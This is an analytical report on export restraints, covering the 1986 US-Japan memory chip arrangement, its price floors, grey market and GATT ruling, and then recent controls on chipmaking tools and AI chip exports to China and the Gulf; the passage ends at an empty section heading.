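The American factories also reduced the effect of the last cut in the ceiling. In March 1992 the ministry lowered it from 2.3 million cars to 1.65 million, but the makers were already exporting only about 1.73 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Car Export Quota to Be Reduced*. Mitsubishi's and Mazda's American plants had run at less than 70 percent of capacity the year before, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, so they had room to replace lost exports. Toyota's plant was nearly full, and a Toyota executive expected the company to lose market share. In 1993 Japanese companies built more cars in the United States than they shipped there for the first time, and the ministry let the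 restraint end the following March.

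## The United States-Japan memory chip arrangement, 1986 to 1991

In 1986 Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling memory chips in the United States at unfairly low prices, and to monitor their prices elsewhere. The arrangement involved price floors and export monitoring but no agreed limit on quantity, so it was not strictly a voluntary export restraint. It still belongs with the other cases because Japan accepted it to avoid American duties, Japanese officials ran much of it, and they ended up restricting supply to raise prices. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, therefore calls it an "antidumping VER", an export restraint that targets price instead of quantity.

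### The chips and the complaints

The dispute concerned two kinds of memory chip. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data a computer is working on and loses it when the power goes off. EPROM (erasable programmable read-only memory) keeps its contents without power until someone erases them with ultraviolet light. Each generation of DRAM was named after its capacity, with a 256K chip storing four times as much as a 64K chip. One company's DRAM could replace another's, so companies competed fiercely on price.

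Japanese companies raised their share of the world DRAM market from under 30 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1986. In 1985, computer sales dipped and memory prices collapsed. The price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by mid-1985, and the price of a 256K DRAM fell from $31 to $3. Intel, Motorola and several other American companies stopped making DRAMs. Only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Idaho, still made them in the United States for sale to other firms.

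American chipmakers accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, which means exporting a product at less than its fair value. Fair value is normally the price in the exporter's home market, but if home sales are below cost, officials calculate a "constructed value" instead. The FTC described the American formula as the cost of materials and manufacture, plus at least 10 percent for general expenses, plus a profit of at least 8 percent, plus packing. If a chip cost $2.00 to make and $0.20 in general expenses, its constructed value before packing would be about $2.38. A company that sold it for $2.30 would be dumping even though it made a profit.

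| Product | Who brought the case | Dumping margins found by mid-1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAMs | Micron, June 1985 | 12 to 35% (final) |
| EPROMs | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor, September 1985 | 22 to 188% (preliminary) |
| DRAMs of 256K and above | US Commerce Department, December 1985 | 20 to 109% (preliminary) |

The margin is the gap between fair value and the American price, as a percentage of the American price. These margins are poor evidence that Japanese companies were trying to drive out their competitors. Irwin points out that Japanese companies were losing money and laying off workers too, and that Japan's share of American 64K DRAM purchases fell from 29 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. Preliminary margins can also be badly wrong. In a similar case in 1992, Commerce used information from Micron to calculate an initial margin of 87 percent for the South Korean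 company Samsung. After the Korean companies supplied their own cost data, Samsung's margin fell to 0.74 percent.

The formula also ignored how quickly the cost of a memory chip falls as its maker gains experience. A company may sensibly set today's price near the cost it expects to reach in a few months. The economist Kenneth Flamm thinks American officials mistook this practice for predatory dumping, according to *Flawed Policy*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his book.

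Alongside the dumping cases, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represented American chipmakers, filed a section 301 petition about access to Japan's market. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if negotiations over access failed.

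Early that year Japan had offered a price floor or an export restraint that would cover only shipments to the United States. The American side refused because computer makers would have had to buy chips on a "high-price island" while their foreign competitors bought them cheaply, and American chipmakers would have lost sales abroad as Japanese companies shipped more chips to other markets. The negotiators had foreseen the main problem with limiting only one market, but the text they agreed on did little to prevent it.

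### What Japan agreed to do

The United States and Japan reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, just before the dumping duties were due to become final, and signed it on 2 September. Japanese companies made "suspension agreements" with the Commerce Department, which in return halted the cases on EPROMs and the newer DRAMs. The governments set out their own commitments in a separate text, *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), which was to last until 31 July 1991.

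| Destination and product | Minimum price | Japan's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States: EPROMs and DRAMs of 256K and above | Commerce set one for each company every quarter | Monitor costs and prices, and prevent sales below fair value |
| United States: other listed chips, including some microprocessors | None set in advance | The same |
| Other countries | None | Monitor costs and prices "as appropriate" |

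Each company gave Commerce its production costs, and Commerce calculated the lowest price at which that company could sell in the United States (GAO, *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement*, 1987). Because each company had its own price floor, an efficient producer could still undercut its competitors.

Exporters also had to report their costs and export prices to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, on a form with 35 entries. If American officials believed a company was selling a monitored chip in the United States for less than its fair value, they could request immediate consultations, which would normally last no more than 14 days. Japan would then take "appropriate actions available under laws and regulations in Japan" to stop such exports.

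Japan made no such promise about other countries, but it agreed to monitor prices there "in order to prevent dumping". The two governments soon disagreed about whether this made Japan responsible for ending the dumping, as the Americans held, or only for monitoring prices, as the ministry said.

Under the arrangement, Japan also promised foreign companies better access to its chip market. In a secret side letter, it recognised the American industry's expectation that the foreign share would rise to slightly above 20 percent within five years. This import target later became the larger of the two grounds for American sanctions.

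Price floors based on production costs could quickly become too high because chipmakers' costs fell every few months. Commerce issued the first floors in August 1986, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Irwin blames old production data, while GAO says Japanese companies had at first refused to provide their costs. Commerce lowered the floors the next quarter after American chipmakers, whose customers were furious, supplied better data.

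To monitor prices, the ministry used an existing system of security export licences. Chip exporters needed these licences because Japan and its Western allies restricted exports of sensitive technology to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. From November 1986 the ministry reviewed costs and prices before it issued a licence, according to *Japan - Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the report of the GATT panel that later examined the arrangement. The ministry said it never refused a licence because of price, but approval could take several months. When some exporters split their contracts into small consignments that needed no licence, the ministry cut the exemption limit from ¥1 million to ¥50,000, and the number of applications almost doubled.

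### Cheap chips from third countries

Japan told the panel that its companies sold fewer chips in the United States after raising their prices there. The surplus, it said, pushed down prices in Japan, where the arrangement set no minimum price. Brokers bought chips in Japan and resold them in third countries, while American electronics companies looked for cheaper supplies abroad, mainly in South East Asia.

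Japan's admission that its controls had been incomplete is good evidence of a grey market, a trade in genuine chips outside the makers' normal distribution channels. It is weaker evidence about who was responsible, because Japan had a reason to blame independent brokers instead of its manufacturers or its own ministry.

Evidence also suggests that the manufacturers themselves sold chips cheaply. The Commerce Department calculated that at the end of February 1987 Japanese companies were selling DRAMs in third countries at an average of 59.4 percent of fair value, and EPROMs at 63.6 percent, though its measure of fair value was disputed. In March the Central Intelligence Agency lured sales agents for the Japanese company Oki into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the American floor price, and US negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. The sale showed that Oki's agents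 would accept a low price, but it can't show how common such sales were, because the CIA arranged it.

Nobody knows how many of these chips reached the United States, so we cannot calculate a leakage rate. GAO found no substantiated data on the size of the grey market, although it found that Japanese companies were respecting the floors on their own American sales. *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl 1992) cites a press report that American customers paid 20 to 40 percent less than Commerce's prices for chips repackaged in third countries. This discount gives an idea of the incentive to evade the floors, but not of how many chips were sold this way.

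American industry made broader claims. In a letter to trade officials in the autumn of 1986, George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which was pressing for a harder line, alleged "outright violations by Japanese companies" in third countries and in Japan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Makers Press for Hard Line on Japan*. Part of the charge was wrong, because the arrangement did not set minimum prices inside Japan.

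Irwin also recounts stories of traders who flew chips from Asia to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car boot could supposedly hold 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip would bring in $50,000 a trip. That difference is doubtful for ordinary memory, because a 256K DRAM cost only about $2.20 in the United States at the end of 1986 and would have had to be almost free in Asia. The difference may have been that large during the September price spike, or on more expensive chips. But chips are very valuable for their size, which also helps people who smuggle AI chips today.

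Companies also found other ways around the price floors. Motorola bought unfinished chips from Toshiba, assembled them in Malaysia and shipped them to the United States. Japanese companies opened production lines in the United States, as Japanese television and car makers had done. Computer makers warned that they might move production abroad, where they could buy cheap chips and ship them to the United States inside finished machines.

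### Production cuts and American tariffs

In January 1987 the US government gave Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the arrangement. The ministry already published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand, and in February it used a revised forecast to persuade companies to make fewer chips, so that fewer would reach the grey market.

Accounts differ on the size of the cut. Irwin gives 10 percent, but Japan said in a position paper it presented to the United States in April that it had guided companies to produce 23 percent less in the first quarter of 1987 than in the last quarter of 1986, and 32 percent less in the second. The position paper is closer to the events, but Japan wrote it to persuade the Americans that it had acted forcefully. Japan later told the GATT panel that the forecasts were only a reference that manufacturers did not have to follow.

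The Semiconductor Industry Association accused the ministry of creating artificial shortages. Irwin finds the complaint baffling, since the association itself had demanded higher prices. If buyers will buy 100 chips at $2 but only 80 at $2.50, a government that wants a price of $2.50 has to keep the other 20 chips off the market. A price floor across many countries therefore implies a limit on supply, even if the agreement doesn't specify one.

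The cuts came too late to prevent sanctions. On 27 March, in the *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement*, President Reagan announced that he intended to raise tariffs on up to $300 million of Japanese goods. He said that dumping in third countries had continued and that American companies' access to Japan's market had not improved. He also welcomed Japan's recent steps and promised to lift the tariffs once both problems were solved.

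The 100 percent tariffs took effect on 17 April and covered laptop and desktop computers, some television sets and some power tools. American officials chose goods that the main Japanese chipmakers exported and that American buyers could mostly get elsewhere. They left out chips, which American computer makers needed.

| Reason for the tariffs | Value of goods covered | When the United States lifted them |
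|---|---|---|
| Dumping in third countries | $135 million | $51 million in June 1987, the other $84 million in November 1987 |
| Access to Japan's market | $165 million | After the new agreement of June 1991 |

Importers also avoided some of the tariffs. American customs treated a complete computer circuit board as a computer, so Japanese companies shipped boards with a few chips missing, and the importers added the chips.

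The tariffs seem to have made Japanese companies more willing to follow the ministry's guidance. Irwin mentions reports that some ministry officials were secretly pleased, because the tariffs had shown companies the consequences of ignoring the ministry. European contract prices loosely fit this account. According to figures the United States gave the panel, a 256K DRAM cost $1.90 in Europe from February to early April and $2.50 by mid-June. Demand for computers was also recovering, so the tariffs and production cuts cannot explain the whole rise.

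### Why memory prices rose in 1988

DRAM prices usually fall quickly after a new generation appears, but the American price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. The shortage delayed new products from Sun Microsystems, Hewlett-Packard and Apple.

One argument, set out in Tech Monitor, is that the arrangement did not cause the chip shortage. Market prices were well above the Commerce Department's price floors, so the floors could not have been holding them up, and ending the arrangement would not have produced any more chips. The industry had also had shortages in 1980 and 1984, before the arrangement existed.

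That is a good argument about the price floors, but it does not rule out the production cuts as a cause. Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to a surge in computer demand together with the cuts, which by 1988 had affected how much capacity companies chose to build. A company that had put off a new production line in 1987 could not catch up in a few months, so ending the arrangement in 1988 might have added few chips immediately, even if the arrangement had helped cause the shortage.

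Bartl adds several other causes of the shortage. American demand for DRAMs grew by 30 percent as Japanese supply fell, AT&T stopped making DRAMs for its own use, a natural disaster hit a Hitachi factory, and manufacturers were switching from 256K chips to the next generation. The shortage ended in mid-1989, when demand for computers weakened.

Flamm argues that the arrangement taught Japanese chipmakers to act as a cartel. In his account, Japan's trade ministry first coordinated their restraint, and the companies later continued it privately. Flamm (1993) sees a similar sequence a quarter of a century earlier, when an American industry asked for protection on strategic grounds and Japanese exporters responded by forming a cartel. After the ministry's intervention faded in 1989, American DRAM prices stayed well above the estimated price floors. Collusion could explain this, but so could a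 few companies each being cautious after the losses of 1985.

The price floors alone probably did not cause the rise in DRAM prices, because EPROMs had price floors too and their prices did not jump. Intel and other American companies had stayed in the EPROM market, and Japanese companies had a much smaller share of it than of the DRAM market. Supply cuts by Japanese companies mattered more in DRAMs, where buyers had few alternatives.

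Whatever caused the shortage, Japanese companies profited from it. Market analysts put their 1988 profits on the newer one-megabit DRAMs at $1.2 billion. Irwin also cites rough calculations by Hufbauer and Elliott that the arrangement cost American chip buyers $1.2 billion, while American chipmakers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. The foreign gain is equivalent to the quota rent under an ordinary export restraint. If the calculations are roughly right, buyers lost more than four dollars for every dollar gained by the American companies the arrangement was supposed to help.

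### The GATT panel's ruling

Other export restraints had mostly escaped legal challenge because the countries outside them gained sales. Japan's attempt to raise chip prices in third countries gave those countries a reason to complain. Singapore said the price of a DRAM there had risen from $1.80 to $2.70, and Hong Kong's electronics companies reported late deliveries. The European Community brought a case, arguing that Japan was breaking the ban on export restrictions in Article XI of the GATT.

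Japan replied that it had restricted nothing. It said that its requests to companies had no legal force, that it had never refused a licence because of price, and that the companies had raised their prices out of self-interest. The United States supported Japan and argued that nothing in the GATT stopped an exporting country from preventing dumping by its own companies.

The panel rejected this defence in March 1988. Article XI prohibits restrictions made effective through quotas, licences or "other measures". The panel reasoned that this wording does not require a law or regulation, so a measure could break the article without being legally binding. It also relied on an earlier ruling that a minimum import price was a restriction on imports, and saw no reason to treat a minimum export price differently.

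But governments make many requests of companies, and the panel did not want to treat all of them as trade restrictions. It set two conditions:

1. There must be reasonable grounds to believe that companies had sufficient incentives to comply, or sufficient reasons to fear not complying.
2. The restriction must depend essentially on government action.

Japan met the first condition because, by April 1987 at the latest, its chipmakers knew that their government had made a commitment to the United States and that Japan would suffer if they undermined it. They also knew that the ministry had enough data to identify any company selling below cost. Although the requests were voluntary, reporting export prices was compulsory, and an exporter who failed to report or lied could face six months in prison.

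For the second condition, the panel looked at what companies had done when the pressure was weaker. Some had kept producing and selling as before between September 1986 and January 1987, so self-interest alone had not been enough to restrain them. Japan's claim that the ministry had merely been watching was also hard to reconcile with its own position paper, which was written to satisfy the Americans and described "recently-ordered production cut-backs" and "more stringent export licensing practices".

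The panel concluded that this system differed from formal export controls in "form rather than substance". It found separately that licensing delays of up to three months were a restriction. It also rejected the argument that a wish to prevent dumping justified the measures, because the GATT's dumping rules allow importing countries to impose duties and do not cover action by exporters. It did not find that Japan had favoured American companies in opening its own market.

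The ruling covered only exports to countries other than the United States, because the European Community had not challenged the American price floors. Japan had already separated price monitoring from licensing in November 1987, and after the ruling it said it would stop monitoring sales to third countries. But the Europeans did not object to price floors in principle, and in 1989 they negotiated minimum prices for Japanese chips in their own market. When governments banned export restraints in 1994, they listed export-price monitoring as one example of a measure the ban covered.

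### Korean producers and the 1991 renewal

South Korean companies were outside the arrangement, and Irwin concludes that higher DRAM prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Supply from third countries had also grown after the restraints on textiles and televisions. Making memory chips took far more capital and skill than making shirts or shoes, so high prices could not attract many newcomers quickly, but they improved the prospects of companies already trying to enter the business. Irwin does not estimate how much of the Korean companies' growth was due to the arrangement.

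American companies did not return to DRAMs in the same way. In 1989 seven of them, including IBM, backed a joint venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 after other large chip buyers declined to commit. Micron and Texas Instruments were the main American beneficiaries in DRAMs, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. Irwin (1996) argues in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that the wider American industry recovered largely because it moved into microprocessors and specialised chips, a shift that had little to do with the arrangement.

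The 1988 price rise turned computer makers against the price floors. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded their own lobby group in 1989, and American trade officials told it to settle its differences with the chipmakers. In October 1990 the two groups jointly proposed that Commerce stop setting minimum prices but keep a fast procedure for new dumping complaints. In return, the chipmakers got the computer makers' support for the 20 percent target in Japan.

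The two governments signed a new five-year agreement on 4 June 1991. They moved the market-share target from the secret letter into the main text and set a new deadline of the end of 1992, but added that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The United States dropped the remaining sanctions. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5 percent just before the first arrangement to 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992.

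South Korea later tried to get a similar deal. When Micron accused Korean companies of dumping DRAMs in 1992, the South Korean government offered to open its chip market further if the United States suspended the case, and the companies offered to monitor their export prices. Micron preferred duties and opposed the offer, so the Commerce Department let the case continue. The final duties ranged from less than 1 percent to about 7 percent.

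## Limits agreed between governments since 2023: chipmaking tools and national chip allotments

In 1986 Japan used security export licences to enforce a trade bargain with the United States. In late January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands promised the United States that they would restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, this time for security reasons. The three governments published no text. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding" because they had not yet settled all the details.

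### A restraint at a third country's request

The American controls of October 2022 stopped US companies from selling China the tools for making advanced chips, but Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over that business. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States needed only those two governments to join, and both agreed within four months, whereas it had spent years bringing outside suppliers into an agreement after Japan's cotton restraint.

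Sources confirmed two of the terms to CSIS. The Netherlands and Japan would not let their companies "backfill", or replace, the American tools, and they would restrict advanced lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto silicon with light. In 2019 the two countries' companies held more than 99 percent of the world market for these machines. The Dutch government had already stopped licensing the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, for China that year. CSIS inferred that the new limit would also cover the next most advanced type, immersion machines.

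This resembles a voluntary export restraint in that the exporting governments administered the limit, accepted it under foreign pressure, and did not make the terms public. But the pressure came from the United States, while the importer was China, which had not asked for the limit and had reason to retaliate. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that China "won't just swallow this". CSIS thinks the three governments kept quiet because of the risk of retaliation.

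The exporters also received no quota rent. Toyota could charge more for each car it shipped under the ceiling, but the Dutch lithography company ASML cannot charge more for machines it is barred from selling. Much as in a voluntary export restraint, the allies did avoid some American restrictions by adopting their own. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any American chips, but exempted tools from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

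Each government then wrote its own rules. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, the Netherlands issued a regulation in June 2023 that required licences for previously uncontrolled tools, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law. The two governments could not easily have acted through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to COCOM, because adding items requires consensus and Russia is a member. Unlike the American controls, the allied rules do not single out China as a whole. Their effect therefore depends largely on how officials decide individual licence applications, and the Dutch government can change its policy on these applications without publishing anything.

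### What still reached China

Chinese chipmakers bought equipment as fast as they could before the American controls of 2022, and they had time to do so again before Japan and the Netherlands imposed theirs. Japan's licence requirement began in July 2023 and the Dutch one in September, and ASML could ship some restricted machines under existing licences until the end of the year. China imported almost $40 billion of chipmaking machines in 2023, 14 percent more than in 2022. In December it imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

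These purchases do not count as leakage, because the sellers shipped the tools lawfully and directly before the limits applied. They still weakened the restraint, because a lithography machine can work for decades. The annual total cannot be used to calculate a leakage rate, because it also includes many tools for making older chips, and no government had tried to stop the export of those tools.

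The Dutch rules also left out two of ASML's older immersion models until September 2024. The allies also lacked controls based on what a plant produced, which the United States relied on heavily. American rules barred sales of any chipmaking equipment to plants where SMIC, the most advanced Chinese maker of processors, produced 14-nanometre chips, but let its plants producing older 28-nanometre chips buy all but the most advanced tools. CSIS finds that allied controls on end use generally cover only weapons of mass destruction and military purposes, though European Union law may allow more. A Dutch or Japanese machine below the technical threshold could therefore go to either kind of plant, unless American law covered it too.

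Parts and servicing matter because the machines already in China need both. CSIS reports that before October 2022, Chinese companies obtained controlled American tools, components and spare parts without licences through firms based in other countries. The United States responded by extending its foreign direct product rules, which CSIS says solved the problem "at least in theory". In 2021, a US government commission on AI had recommended that the three countries refuse lithography licences, partly to prevent Chinese companies from repairing or replacing their equipment.

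The Netherlands widened its rules again in April 2025, but differences between the allied and American controls remained an issue in Washington in late 2026. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November lawmakers were pushing to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the MATCH Act, aims to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

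### The diffusion rule and its national allotments

Unlike the tool restrictions, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, set a numerical ceiling, which applied to chips going to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in January 2025, a week before the administration left office. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes three tiers of countries: allies that could receive unlimited chips, a large middle group that could receive limited numbers, and countries of concern, such as China, that the rule aimed to keep from getting them. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, these allies and partners could import chips under a new licence exception.

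The rule allotted each middle-tier country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

**790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100 chips**

The diffusion rule measured allotments in TPP, which avoided the product upgrading that had weakened Japan's car ceiling. A chip with four times the H100's TPP would have used four times as much of a country's allotment, so the country could have imported only about 12,500 of them. But the allotment did not depend on a country's size or past purchases, so India would have had the same allotment as Iceland.

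A country could double its allotment, to about 100,000 H100s, by signing an agreement with the United States on technology security. Japan had accepted its restraints to avoid a penalty, whereas a middle-tier government would have signed to import more chips. Companies could also apply for separate authorisations for their data centres, including, for American and allied firms, a single approval covering sites in many countries.

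Small orders would have been hard to police. A buyer could have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of its country's allotment. Ten companies under common control could have split a large order to stay under that limit. If nobody noticed the connection, they could have imported 17,000 chips a year, a third of a three-year national allotment. Japanese memory chip exporters had split their contracts for the same reason.

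The allotments were never enforced, so it is unknown how well they would have worked. Companies had to comply with most of the rule by 15 May 2025, according to GAO. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that two days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release announcing this was itself a rule, which would have brought it under a law that lets Congress review new regulations. The allotments remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026.

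### The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time, and it began in the Gulf. The United States had effectively stopped shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in late 2023. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), explains that both countries had close technology ties with Chinese companies, and that American officials feared the chips would end up in China. In May 2025, the same week his administration dropped the diffusion rule, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced large chip deals.

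Many of the terms were secret or unsettled. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* said that the administration had yet to disclose, "or perhaps even determine", crucial details. The published quantities come from company plans, press reports and licence announcements, which are easy to confuse.

| Date | Buyer | Quantity | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
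| May 2025 | UAE | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year | Preliminary agreement, as Reuters reported it |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips | The company's purchase plan |
| November 2025 | G42, UAE, and Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips each | US export authorisation |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia chips | Plan for deployment in phases from late 2026 |

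G42 is an Abu Dhabi-backed technology company, and Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The first licences for the deals were not reported until early October 2025, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*.

The authorisations of November 2025 were small compared with the companies' plans. Humain's 35,000 chips were 6 percent of the 600,000 it said the same day it would buy. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster. Humain's October 2026 plan allows up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 320,000 chips, so G42's 35,000 would fill roughly a ninth of the cluster. But G42's chips alone would have exceeded the diffusion rule's basic ceiling for the whole UAE, since a GB300 has at least twice the TPP of an H100.

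Deliveries are harder to trace than authorisations, with the exception of Microsoft's. The company announced in November 2025 that it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Humain's latest programme had barely begun by the end of 2026, and Hancock reports that its large-scale deployments should start in mid-2027.

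The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", but The Cipher Brief reports that this promise did not satisfy a group of Democratic senators. The legally binding conditions were in the export licences. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that they included limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE.

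In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring those licences for selected buyers. The new rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

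The rule sets no limit on quantity. Sales to other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, as do sales to an approved buyer if any final user is not on the list. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption, although Leber and colleagues expect it to seek one.

Leber and colleagues warned in August that the change had removed the limits on Chinese remote access along with the licences. The November 2026 rule restores some of those limits. The July rule had kept all licence requirements based on how a buyer uses the chips, and the November rule adds another. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The July exemption does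 not appear to protect G42 from the new requirement. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold before the November rule have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

### The tiered rule of 2026

In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a worldwide rule on AI chip exports. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on 6 March that companies would need American permission for virtually all such exports. The draft set its tiers by the size of the purchase, rather than by country as the diffusion rule had. Freifeld, citing a document seen by Reuters, reports that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the American government. For 200,000 or more, the department considered asking the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

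Allies would have had to bargain too, although the diffusion rule had exempted the closest ones. The reported thresholds also counted chips rather than TPP, so if the final rule had kept that unit, a buyer could have stayed in a lower tier by ordering fewer, more powerful chips.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. An official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) called the discussions preliminary. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. In November, BIS (2026) described its own remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, a sign that responsibility was still divided.

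The United States has not issued a replacement with national allotments. The Commerce Department's trade promotion arm launched a separate American AI Exports Program three days after the withdrawal. Fudan University treats the program as a parallel initiative, though it is sometimes mistaken for a replacement. The licence requirements that BIS added for five countries in November exempt buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sales.

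### Whether allotments are worth having

The best argument for allotments is that they give the exporting government bargaining power, because it can ask for something each time a country wants more chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States could use the Gulf agreements this way to align the region's technology with American goals. Leber and colleagues think the United States has since wasted that bargaining power. In their view, the UAE made no new security commitments in July 2026 and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

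That may understate what the United States received. The July rule cites the UAE's help in operations against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision with American strategy towards Iran. But most of this had already happened, so offering unlimited chips in return gives the UAE little reason to do anything further. The deadline for G42 and Core42 gives the United States more leverage, because they lose their exemption automatically if they do nothing. Even then, the United States could stop future shipments but could not take back chips already in Abu Dhabi.

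Allotments can also make buyers easier to trace, if a country has to divide a limited number of chips among a few approved data centres. Governments can get the same benefit without a national ceiling by naming the companies that may receive chips, as the UAE list does, provided they keep the list short.

The diffusion rule showed how much friendly countries can resent a ceiling. Its middle tier included Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, and Morrison Foerster notes that American partners and allies joined the industry in protesting the rule. Countries that cannot get enough American chips may also look elsewhere. ECFR reports that after the 2023 restrictions, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, although Gulf policymakers preferred American technology. Leber and colleagues see a similar wish for alternatives in Emirati and Saudi investments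 in French AI and quantum computing companies. Those investments continued after the United States relaxed its limits, so the limits cannot be the only cause.

Verification is the most serious weakness. An allotment measures how much computing power enters a country, but officials can learn little from it about who uses that power. Of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October plan, 50 are for an American customer that the company has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Chips can also leave the country after being counted. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but Leber and colleagues argue that it lost both visibility and legal authority there when it gave up the licences. A data centre can change its customers far more easily than a country can resell its chips. The November rule covers such changes,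 but officials will often have to learn of them from the operator, which earns money from the customer.

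## Nvidia's licensed sales to China, 2025 and 2026

While the Trump administration was negotiating chip sales with the Gulf states, it was bargaining with Nvidia over what the company could sell in China. They arrived at a ceiling tied to American sales and a 25 percent charge. China's own government seems to have limited the trade more than either measure did, keeping most of the chips out for much of 2026.

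### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the 2023 US limits on chip performance. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the chip anyway, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government relented in July. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated him down.

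Unlike the Japanese carmakers, Nvidia was paying to escape a limit. The US government probably collected very little, because Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. The government's 15 percent share of that would be $7.5 million.

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The US government would take 25 percent. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, calls this an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes it to Huang and Trump. The second account fits later events better. The published conditions bind only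 the exporter and its customers, and Beijing then restricted the imports that the first account implies it had negotiated.

### Turning an export charge into a tariff

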